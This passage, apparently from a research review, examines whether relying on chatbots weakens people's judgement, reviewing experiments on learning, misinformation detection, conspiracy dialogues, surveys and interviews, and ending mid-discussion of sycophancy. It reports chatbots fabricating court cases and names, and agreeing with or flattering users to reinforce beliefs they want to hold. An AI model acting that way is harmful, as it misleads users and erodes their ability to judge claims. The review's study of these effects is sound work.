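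*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that the effects did not vary significantly with the subject, the length of the course, the type of learning task or the AI platform. Studies using newer models didn't report reliably different effects from those using older ones either, perhaps because the coursework rarely needed the extra ability. None of these categories captures the difference that matters, which is whether students asked for explanations or for answers. The pooled estimates also apply to Anna's case only to the extent that the underlying studies tested students without AI.

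In the trial most like Anna's evenings, Mittal and colleagues asked people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries turned off. The ChatGPT group scored lower on average on a test of what they had learned, especially on questions that required them to evaluate information. According to the researchers, ChatGPT tended to offer ready-made solutions rather than general principles, and its users let it choose much of the information for them. Contractor and Reyes also compared ordinary ChatGPT with ordinary search, but their result conflicts with this one. The trials differed in length, subject, participants and rewards, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

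### Three explanations of a lower score

People who do worse alone after practising with AI may never have learned the skill, may be trying less hard now that the help is gone, or may have lost a skill they once had. A single test score cannot distinguish these explanations, which would mean very different things for Anna.

The coding trial and the study of Brazilian students are mainly about skills and knowledge that people never acquired. The developers did not know Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The Turkish pupils were reviewing topics they had met in class but were still learning. Even in the fraction experiments, the group without AI had more practice. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which would favour people who had worked it out for themselves a few minutes earlier.

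Reduced effort probably explains some of the results in Liu and colleagues' experiments, since the AI users skipped more problems in the first fraction experiment and in the reading experiment. The researchers suggest that working something out feels slower and harder after a run of instant answers, and that people who don't work alone never find out what they can do. Participants may simply have resented losing the assistant, with no money at stake to keep them going. Liu and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers on the final problems, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to effort. They also didn't repeat the test the next day to see whether the effect lasts, and they say they don't know if it persists for even a few hours. Reduced effort is a less likely explanation in the Turkish school, where the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

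The evidence that people lost a skill they already had is the weakest. In the second fraction experiment, participants who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the ones they had solved before the assistant appeared. This drop is weak evidence of a lost skill, because two of the three final problems were harder than the early ones and adults do not forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. A proper test would follow people who were already good at something through months of relying on AI and compare them with a group who carried on without it. The closest evidence comes from doctors' detection rates after their clinics introduced AI, but those doctors were not randomly assigned to use it.

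The assistant in the fraction experiments had the correct solutions, so lost practice and effort could explain why its users did worse, but one kind of deception, false information, could not. False information probably doesn't explain the result of the reading experiment either, since GPT-5 should rarely fail at questions of that level. An accurate chatbot can therefore lower people's performance once it is taken away, at least briefly.

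Anna could presumably judge a story about a vaccine to some extent before she opened ChatGPT. If she has become worse at it, she has either lost a skill or stopped making the effort. Experiments that give people a session with fractions or an unfamiliar programming package can't distinguish between the two. A month-long study of how well people spot false news is closer to her situation.

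## Repeated use over weeks and the ability to spot false news

The most direct test of whether chatbots weaken people's ability to tell true from false is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty-eight dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

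Participants judged whether news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. One real item showed the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 reassembled in a hangar, and one fake item, made with AI, showed violent clashes in San Francisco over a ban on same-sex marriage. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for up to nine exchanges and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

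The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer and removed the 6 of 55 items that it misclassified, so false information from the chatbot probably does not explain what followed. Participants who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right kept theirs in 99%.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same items, after discussing them with the chatbot rather than before | 21.3 points higher, on average |
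| New items judged alone just after using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | 15.3 points lower (p < .001) |
| Items judged alone before using the chatbot that day, week 4 against week 0 | 6.8 points lower (p = .127) |

The 6.8-point fall is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Its p-value of .127 means that if nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in eight.

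### Which figure measures lasting ability

The 15-point fall was the figure that reached the public. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline in unassisted performance "compared to before the study started". That is not quite right, because the starting point was a test that participants took in week 0, just after talking to the chatbot. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, is more careful and specifies that the decline was in performance "immediately after using AI".

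A test of whether a month of asking ChatGPT has made someone worse at judging vaccine stories would need to take place before they use it that day, so the 6.8-point fall is closer to a measure of lasting ability. Rani and colleagues interpret this smaller fall as a sign that people recover between sessions, and they suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger one.

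But the estimate of the smaller fall is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with no change and with a lasting loss as large as the publicised one. Accuracy before using the chatbot was 3.4 points higher in week 2 than in week 0, though that difference was also not significant. The study gives good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, but it does not establish the lasting damage that the paper's abstract suggests they may have done.

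### Why people did worse after using the chatbot

Almost all of the 15.3-point fall was on fake items. Accuracy on them dropped by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants' discernment therefore seems to have fallen during those last few minutes of the session, because if they had only become more inclined to answer "real", they should also have got more of the real items right. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the chatbot to check for them became less vigilant.

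Nobody in the study did the same task without a chatbot, so other explanations are possible. People may get worse at spotting fakes in the third session of any such study because they are bored. Tiredness is a weaker explanation, since participants were presumably tired at the end of the first session too, but the later sessions were slightly longer, with two old items added to the final test. The researchers also divided their 49 items among the three sessions, so the last fakes may have been harder to spot. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that a difference between two sets of items of unknown difficulty does not measure learning or lost skill.

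The numbers are also small. Each session ended with four new items, so a fall of 15.3 points means that the average person got about 0.6 fewer of them right. Dropout alone can't explain the fall, because the analysis covers the same 67 people throughout. But people who complete three sessions may respond to a chatbot differently from those who drop out.

Participants also spent only about two hours judging and chatting over the month, in three sessions of about 40 minutes each. Anna might exceed that in a few weeks of ordinary use. It would be surprising if so little exposure weakened an ability that people had built up over years of reading the news.

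### Questions, answers and the feeling of progress

Rani and colleagues also examined whether some conversation styles correlated with how well people judged fake items unaided. They used a language model to sort the chatbot's moves into 21 types, then calculated correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Guiding questions, such as asking which details the person could verify, correlated with higher accuracy both before people used the chatbot (0.46) and just afterwards (0.29). Giving the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy beforehand (−0.31), and asking people how confident they felt correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42).

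Danry concludes in MIT News that systems that ask questions help people learn better than systems that tell them the answer. That may be true, but these correlations only weakly support it. The chatbot was instructed to change the minds of people who were wrong, so it more often had reason to give the answer and list facts when talking to someone who was already bad at the task. With so many types of move and three measures of accuracy, a few correlations would also look significant by chance.

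About a quarter of the participants (18 of 67) came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them. One said in week 0 that it had taught her nothing, but by week 4 said it had taught her to compare credible sources. The paper describes this group as feeling more capable while their performance declined, which would make their self-trust too high. But the decline it cites is the average for the whole sample, so some of those 18 may have improved. The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. The paper uses the same remarks by one participant, who had become "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts, to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

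### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

A better-known experiment found that conversations with a chatbot can have lasting benefits. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, averaging 8.4 minutes in total. A control group chatted with it about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

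In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Belief had not significantly recovered ten days or two months later. A second, larger experiment found an immediate fall of 12.3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled chatbot claims as true. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, later extended the method to beliefs with much older origins.

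These findings are compatible with the MIT study because correcting a belief is different from teaching a skill. Suppose a friend sends Anna a photograph of an empty hospital ward as proof that an epidemic was invented, and ChatGPT convinces her that the picture is ten years old. She may remember that for the rest of her life, but it won't help her judge the next photograph unless she also noticed how ChatGPT worked out the date and can do the same herself.

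The participants in the MIT study had little chance to learn how the chatbot spotted false news. It searched the web for each headline, but according to its instructions, the participants could neither look anything up nor read its sources. In a small pilot, the chatbot classified every item correctly when it had both the picture and the search results. With the picture and headline but no search, it was right only 43% of the time, partly because it declined to answer about a fifth of the items. Since the chatbot itself did badly at the task without search, it's not surprising that talking to it didn't make the participants good at it.

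Costello and colleagues did find some effect on beliefs that the chatbot never discussed. In the first experiment, participants also rated 15 other popular conspiracy theories. Belief in the ones they had accepted at the outset fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group, and a difference between the groups remained after two months. Participants may have learned to evaluate such theories. They could equally have become more suspicious of anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory, which would also lower their belief in 15 false ones. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, but they made up only 1.2% of cases.

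Trattner proposes testing for a skill by giving people new claims, both true and false, after a delay and without AI. He also insists on stating what the AI users are being compared with. In his invented example, people who practised checking claims, whether with AI or alone, later judge 70% of new claims correctly, while people who did not practise judge 60% correctly. Practising with AI therefore improves people's judgement in this example, but no more than practising alone does.

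### Later experiments with a comparison group

Two larger experiments from 2026 used a similar design. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 640 Americans to one of three groups. One group checked claims with an AI system that gave them a verdict and its sources. Another used a version that guided them through the evidence, and the third read unrelated news. Immediately afterwards, both AI groups judged about 84% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% in the news group.

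Participants who returned ten days later judged five new claims without the AI. The group that had received verdicts got 61% right, the guided group 59% and the news group 61%. Using the AI had neither taught people to check claims nor measurably harmed their ability to do so.

Even the corrections had largely faded. On claims they had already seen, the two AI groups fell from about 85% to 58%, while the news group fell from 58% to 49%. Participants in Costello and colleagues' study kept their new beliefs much better, perhaps because they had used their own evidence to argue about one theory that mattered to them, rather than checking a series of claims that a researcher had picked.

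Churina and colleagues later added 321 people who checked the claims on their own, using their usual websites or tools. At the follow-up, this group got 77% of the new claims right, far more than any other group. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people between this group and the others, and only 46% of it returned, compared with 67 to 75% of the rest, so those who came back may have been the keenest or most capable. The advantage survived the researchers' checks for dropout, and if practising alone caused it, that would be strong evidence that the AI groups had missed out on valuable practice. But a gain of 16 points would be surprisingly large for one short session.

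Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, ran an experiment in the United States, India and Singapore, with about 2,200 people in the main analysis. They used genuine photographs with false captions. Some participants discussed these with a chatbot that asked them questions in five steps before giving its verdict. Others saw either links to sources or a written explanation, and a control group got no correction. The chatbot improved discernment at first by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and was the only one of the three corrections with a statistically significant effect.

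After a week without the chatbot, its users' scores had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group (p = .090). Jaidka and colleagues think this points to a real decline. Even if it does, the chatbot had initially raised scores by about 0.07 points, so the loss roughly cancels the gain and doesn't clearly leave people worse off than if they had never used it. In India, the decline also appeared on claims the chatbot had not discussed, which the researchers see as a possible sign that it harmed people's judgement of new claims. That result is worth replicating, but a statistical test showed no evidence that the effect differed between countries, and the overall estimate is close to zero.

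The chatbot in this experiment asked the kind of questions associated with better judgement in the MIT study, but its benefit did not last. A few minutes of questions may be too little teaching. Jaidka and colleagues note that even an hour of in-person media-literacy training produced no measurable improvement in an earlier Indian study.

Both experiments had a control group but only one session with the AI, while the MIT study had repeated sessions but no control group. So none of them can show what years of nightly questions would do to someone like Anna.

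### When the AI is wrong

An inaccurate chatbot can mislead people without affecting their own ability to spot false news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw one written by people. The model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and two as unsure. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled only three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure.

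The human fact-checks improved discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks made no significant difference on average, but they reduced belief by about 13 points in true headlines that the model had labelled false, and raised it by 9 points in false headlines that the model had labelled uncertain.

The second effect may reflect a sensible inference. Thirteen of the fifteen headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true, so a reader who noticed how readily it called other headlines false could take its doubt as a sign that a headline was true. Franker statements of uncertainty can therefore also mislead people if the chatbot is unsure much more often about true claims than false ones. The error rates are out of date, since a current model that searches the web would confirm many more true headlines. But the experiment also shows why a high success rate on false claims is not enough,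 since people need help believing true news as well as rejecting false news.

Repeated exposure to a biased AI can also change the judgements people make before they see its answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the displays were sadder. The researchers had trained an image classifier on the answers of earlier participants, who had said "more sad" 53% of the time. The classifier amplified this slight bias, labelling 65% of displays "more sad".

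New participants did 150 rounds alone and showed no overall lean. For the next 300 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's gradually shifted toward "more sad", from 51% in the first block of these rounds to 61% in the last. Another group saw answers from people instead of the classifier and did not shift this way. Participants who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person shifted less.

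Participants made every judgement themselves before they saw the AI's, so lost practice can't explain this result. They learned a bias from a source they took to be good at the task. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from such a source can be rational, and they found that people's judgements improved when the AI was accurate. Rani and colleagues' participants did not improve with an accurate chatbot, but they discussed only four varied news items per session, while Glickman and Sharot's saw hundreds of very similar displays with an immediate verdict on each.

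The experiment makes it plausible that repeated errors in one direction can alter judgement, although it used a classifier rather than a chatbot, and glancing at twelve faces is very different from reading an argument about vaccines. If ChatGPT were consistently a little too dismissive of reports about side effects, Anna might gradually become too dismissive of them as well, even if she always made up her own mind before asking.

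## Surveys, interviews and evidence from earlier tools

Researchers studying chatbot use over more than a few weeks have mostly asked people what they do with chatbots and how they think it affects them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 of them were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The evidence that covers years comes from other technology, such as satellite navigation.

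### Confidence and checking at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and about 72% were under 35. Participants described 936 occasions when they had used AI, such as when a nurse had it write a leaflet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes. For each occasion, they said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

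Participants said they had thought critically on 59% of the occasions. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if one person had a 60% chance of reporting it for a task, a similar person with one more point of confidence in the AI would have a chance of about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone was associated with odds about 30% higher.

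These results fit the critics' account, in which trust in a chatbot leads people to stop checking. They also fit the opposite account, in which people who check a lot catch the AI's mistakes and so lose confidence in it. Expertise could also explain the results, since someone who knows a subject well is confident about it and notices more to question. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

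Thinking less critically is not always a fault. One participant skipped critical thinking because ChatGPT usually gives good answers to straightforward factual questions, a fair reason if true. Others said the task was trivial or that they had no time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they used AI to save time and couldn't "ponder over the result". Such time pressure would discourage people from checking even if they had no false beliefs about the chatbot.

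Participants also defined critical thinking broadly, including rewording a prompt, making sure that code ran, and toning down an abstract in which the AI had called the research groundbreaking. Before asking any questions, the researchers showed them examples of critical thinking with AI. This probably helped people recognise it in their own work, but it may also have given them an idea of how a conscientious worker would answer.

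Participants said that AI reduced the effort of understanding and organising ideas 79% of the time, and of evaluating and checking 55% of the time. They may have been thinking less, or thinking just as much with better support. Lee and colleagues noticed that some people confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Some effort also shifted to verifying the AI's information, which 56 participants mentioned having to do, including a lawyer who spent valuable time looking for invented material.

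The survey is relevant to self-trust, which includes confidence in doing a task alone. If years of reliance had made Anna less confident in judging vaccine stories, she might now question ChatGPT's verdicts less and so rely on it more. This loop is plausible, but measuring confidence once can't reveal it. The researchers also didn't test what participants could do alone, so they couldn't tell whether participants' confidence was well founded.

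### What Gerlich's questionnaire measured

In a better-known survey, *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) recruited 666 people in Britain through social media and found that those who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores. He concluded that they offload their thinking to AI and that this weakens their critical thinking.

The scores came from eight questions in which people rated themselves, for example on how often they evaluate their sources and how often they reflect on their own biases. Gerlich names the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment as one basis for the questionnaire. In that test, people evaluate arguments and work through everyday problems, but the printed questionnaire contains no such tasks. In one question, people rate how confident they are that they can tell fake news from legitimate news, so overestimating this ability raises their score.

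Four of the eight questions ask how suspicious people are of AI, such as whether they question the assumptions behind what it tells them. Someone who avoids AI out of distrust would score well on these even if they believed everything they read in the newspaper. Some of the correlation between using AI and scoring badly may therefore exist only because people who distrust AI use it less. The questions about offloading also have a problem, because they ask about using Google and setting phone reminders and never mention chatbots.

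Even a perfect test of critical thinking would not rule out reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Suppose Ben, the history student, has never liked comparing sources, while his flatmate enjoys it. When chatbots arrive, Ben starts using them often and his flatmate rarely does. A survey would then find that the heavier user thinks less critically, although neither has changed. Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of 299 students has the same problem.

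Gerlich tries to get closer to a cause with a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. Offloading accounted for about 60% of the link between AI use and critical thinking. But the analysis assumes the order of events. Gerlich asked all the questions at one time, so the results could equally come from people who dislike thinking things through, offload more of it, and end up using more AI.

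The paper also contains errors that make its figures hard to rely on. It gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one place and −0.68 in another. The first figure would mean that AI use accounts for 24% of the variation in scores, and the second 46%. A table that is supposed to show the effect of AI use has rows for education, gender, occupation and age, but none for AI use. According to the breakdown of participants, nobody in the sample left education after high school, yet the paper describes two of the interviewees it quotes as high school graduates.

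Another table, on how often people do things that need deep concentration, was originally a copy of the table on critical thinking. Gerlich (2025) replaced it in *Correction* and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The education figures are still identical in both tables, although they are meant to describe different things.

*Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, from a teaching centre at the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a critique by N. Pookins that makes some of the same objections to the questionnaire. Pookins also suspects that an AI wrote the paper, but that would not change what the questionnaire measures.

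Almost half of Gerlich's participants had doctorates, so the sample is also a poor guide to the public. But the self-reports are a bigger weakness. If relying on chatbots did damage people's judgement, it might also damage their judgement of their own thinking, and their answers to a questionnaire would then understate the harm. The answers could also suggest harm where there was none, because people who have read that AI makes them stupid may start to describe themselves that way. Several of Gerlich's 50 interviewees said they feared they were losing the ability to think critically, but they may have been mistaken.

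### False answers that people notice

Self-reports are more useful for learning how people react when a chatbot's answers disappoint them. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had received answers they considered deceptive. The researchers used "deceptive" broadly. The most common problem was oversimplified answers, which 54% of participants had encountered, followed by outdated information (42%). Others had received misleading or fabricated answers. About 52% said they got deceptive answers sometimes, and 41% said rarely.

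About 54% of participants went on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 of them. Nine decided whether to check an answer by how much was at stake, and eight had cut down on using ChatGPT for the kind of task it had failed at. One had not thought of checking until she noticed a mistake. Some had trusted it little at first and came to trust it more as they found it useful.

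People learning how far to trust a new source would behave in much the same way, so these interviews are some evidence against the idea that users simply surrender their judgement. But Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had noticed a deceptive answer, so the percentages cover only the errors that people catch and leave out the most successful deceptions. If Anna had taken part after receiving her fictitious court case, she wouldn't have mentioned it unless someone had already told her that the case didn't exist.

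The only interviewee who said he checked almost every answer in detail, a solicitor, also said that he felt "incompetent" when an answer was about something unfamiliar, and would then take it as the truth. A marketing manager asked for a list of leading thinkers in her industry and received a mixture of real people and invented ones. She knew the industry well enough to notice, but all the names would have seemed plausible to someone outside it.

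The survey also describes fairly light use of older models. About 61% of participants used ChatGPT only once a week, and the interviews took place in early 2024. None of the 12 interviewees had suffered serious consequences from a deceptive answer. When they talked about danger, most had other people in mind, such as children, the elderly and young students.

### Seeing dependence in other people

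Software developers show the same tendency more clearly. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Nearly all said AI makes people dependent, but nearly all said this had not happened to them. One man described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but said he used AI to explain things and to learn.

It is unclear whether the developers were deceiving themselves when they denied depending on AI, because self-deception requires a false belief and nobody tested whether they could work without it. They had a motive to deny it, since admitting dependence would be unpleasant at the start of a career, and philosophers who think that chatbot users deceive themselves could cite them as an example. But some of them may have been right. Most said they used AI mainly where they could check the result, and one woman said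 she used it only for things she already knew how to do.

A developer could also wrongly believe that others are more dependent than she is without wanting to believe it. She sees all the checking she does herself but only the finished code of her colleagues, so she may underestimate how careful they are. Or the interviewees may have known they were dependent and preferred not to say so. Bastos and Ribeiro found participants partly through a personal network, which could make such an admission more awkward.

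If the 13 developers are typical of the colleagues they were talking about, either dependence on AI is rarer than they think or more of them are dependent than they say. Having them work without AI for a week would show which. If they turned out to be wrong about themselves, the cause could be simple overconfidence, unless the developers who most wanted to be independent made the largest errors.

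Two developers did admit to a problem. One was afraid of feeling lost in more complex situations. The other said that even having to switch from Claude to another company's model would wreck him. He also said that with AI he was capable of anything and could probably send a rocket to NASA, "but without it, no". He seems to have a clear idea of where his own ability stops, even though the claim sounds like inflated self-trust. His confidence would be excessive only if he took full credit for what he does with AI.

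Other developers trusted themselves less. The one who feared feeling lost thought he would never be as good a programmer as people who had learned without AI, because he forgot what he learned from it more easily than what he learned from his own mistakes. Another felt that the credit for his work belonged to the tool. These doubts may be accurate, since in Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who had an assistant learned less about a new programming package and reported learning less.

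The developers also did not always follow their principle of using AI only where they could check its work. One let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding the rule himself. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to reverse some operations. This developer's employer was among those that set deadlines on the assumption that staff would use AI. So even someone who knows when to check AI's work may not be able to do it.

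Farhat interviewed 45 people aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT every day, which is closer to Anna's habit. Some had begun to doubt their own judgement more, while those who used ChatGPT selectively felt more confident. Both changes that critics predict therefore occur, at least in how users describe themselves. But selective use may not have made people confident, since those who already trusted themselves probably found it easier to leave ChatGPT alone when they didn't need it. We also can't tell from the interviews whose view of themselves was accurate.

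### Doctors and pilots

The most discussed test of how well people work unaided after longer use of AI was in medicine and did not involve a chatbot. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the video. According to Margondai and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without this software before and after it became routine in their clinics. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

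Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, the doctors already had the skill. If the software caused the fall, people can get worse at something they do well after a period of relying on AI for part of it.

But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods that differed in more than the software. Critics pointed out that the patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Only 19 doctors took part. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

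An earlier randomised trial found that software of this kind did not help doctors detect more growths. Margondai and colleagues think this complicates the claim that doctors came to depend on a helpful tool. But they may still have depended on it, because a doctor who expects the software to flag growths may look less carefully, even if it adds little.

The software does not talk, give reasons or claim to understand anyone, and the study contains no sign that it misled the doctors. If it did make them worse, the likely cause is lost practice or lower vigilance. The study therefore gives some support to the fear that people lose skills by using AI, but it does not support the claim that deception causes the loss.

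Research by Casner and colleagues (2014) found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. This is not encouraging for someone in Anna's position, because the skills that faded were the ones most like judgement. However, Anna can take all evening over a story about a vaccine, whereas a pilot whose instruments fail has to work out what is happening within minutes.

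### Navigation, memory and ageing

Critics of offloading tend to favour the example of satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) followed people for three years and found that spatial memory declined more steeply among habitual users. Those users also had worse spatial memory at the start of the study.

The follow-up makes this stronger evidence than Gerlich's survey. People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to buy a satnav, which could explain why users do badly at the start. That doesn't so easily explain why they get worse faster. Still, the researchers did not decide who would use a satnav, and people whose memory for places is beginning to fail may use one more for that reason. The decline was also in a skill very close to the one the device had taken over, so it is weak evidence of a general loss of judgement.

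The "Google effect" concerns a different ability, memory. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people remember information less well if they expect to have access to it later, though they may remember where to find it. The idea soon became a standard reference in discussions of worries about technology and the mind, and Gerlich relies on it throughout. Margondai and colleagues mention the effect only as history, and report that parts of the original work have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, which reran prominent experiments.

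Žnidarič and colleagues, by contrast, call the effect well documented and cite later work to support it. The failed replications make the 2011 paper a weak foundation for claims about chatbots, but they do not prove that there is no effect. People probably do try less hard to memorise a phone number if they have saved it. Even if the effect is real, it is a change in what people remember. Anna could forget how long cooked rice keeps, look it up every time, and still be as good as ever at telling a good answer from a bad one.

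Closer study has weakened the case for other fears about technology. Recent meta-analyses described by Žnidarič and colleagues suggest that the effect of a nearby smartphone on people's thinking is often indistinguishable from zero, and that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, accounts for much of the impairment reported earlier. The same review covers "digital dementia", the theory that devices cause something like the mental decline of old age. Although the reviewers set out to collect evidence of harm, they include work that found these fears to be vastly overstated.

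Benge and Scullin (2025) found a link in the opposite direction when they combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults. Those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This fits a theory, called "technological reserve", that using technology helps protect the ageing mind. The result would be surprising if handing tasks to machines steadily wore down people's general mental abilities.

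Reverse causation is a problem here too. Learning to use a new phone takes memory and patience, so people in the early stages of decline may stop using devices or never start. Technology users would then look healthier even if the technology had not helped them. This possibility calls for as much caution about this reassuring result as about Gerlich's survey.

Cognitive impairment is also a much coarser measure than the ability to spot a false claim, since a person with no impairment can still believe an invented precedent. So Benge and Scullin's analysis counts mainly against the broad prediction that people who rely on technology will decline mentally in general. It doesn't rule out the narrower fear that Anna will get worse at the particular things she no longer does herself.

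### What a chatbot takes over

The comparison with earlier tools holds for skills that people stop practising. The evidence from drivers and pilots makes it plausible that Anna could get worse at judging vaccine stories if she always left them to ChatGPT. It gives less reason to expect her memory for faces or her ability to plan a holiday to suffer too.

The comparison is less apt when the tool is wrong. A driver whose satnav sends her down a closed road soon finds out, because a barrier blocks the way. Anna may repeat ChatGPT's mistake about a vaccine for years without anything correcting it.

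Older tools also left more of the thinking to people. ChatGPT can give Anna reasons for a conclusion and answer her objections, so it does the work that might have shown her the conclusion was wrong. A driver who has lost her sense of direction can still read a street sign, but someone who had lost the ability to weigh reasons would have trouble checking the ones she was given.

Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts to its user, which brings risks of dependence and manipulation as well as lost skill. They also point out that Otto can safely believe his notebook without checking it, but nobody should treat a language model that way. They think a good user consults the model as she would another person, rather than treating it as part of her own mind.

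This difference limits what we can learn about deception from the older evidence. A calculator doesn't express unwarranted confidence in its answers, and a satnav doesn't offer the driver sympathy. Studies of drivers can therefore help us estimate the danger of losing practice, but not the danger of being misled by fluent and confident prose.

A chatbot's ability to give reasons can also help its user learn. A satnav that announces the next turning teaches its user very little about finding the way, and a calculator shows only the result. ChatGPT can explain how it decided that a photograph was ten years old, or give Anna a new example to try herself. She might then become better at judging such things than if she had used a search engine. That depends on whether she asks for the explanation and works through it, which a questionnaire about how often she opens ChatGPT would not measure.

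## Agreeable chatbots and beliefs users want to hold

Suppose Anna snapped at her sister during a family lunch. She doesn't want to apologise, so she would like to believe that her sister provoked her on purpose, and she is about 60% sure that she did. She describes the lunch to ChatGPT, which takes her side. If Anna then stops questioning that belief, she may be deceiving herself, because in Mele's account a desire can bias how people gather and weigh evidence. But she may just have trusted a bad adviser. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, could lead to either result.

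### Why chatbots agree with their users

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their choices encourages sycophancy as well as an assured tone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, explain that developers commonly use these choices to train a preference model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training. Most of these choices reflect only what people liked at the time. Someone might approve of an answer and a few days later regret having followed it.

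Training doesn't always push chatbots toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 360 conversations designed to draw Claude into replies such as confirming a dubious claim or making a personal decision for the user. They generated 32 replies to each and selected the ones that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. This selection didn't substantially change the share of such replies. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset a tendency to favor agreement.

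An agreeable chatbot can also give users reasons for what they already want to believe. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans told a chatbot which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the participant's leaning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming reply whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. ChatGPT might likewise remind Anna that her sister knew the subject was a sore one, without asking whether her sister had had a bad week.

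### What five agreements are worth

Anna is 60% sure that her sister meant to provoke her, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Suppose ChatGPT agrees with her five times that evening, and she treats each reply as independent evidence that doubles the odds. The odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 to 1, and she ends up 98% sure.

A reply should double her odds only if ChatGPT is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. The general rule is

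new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong).

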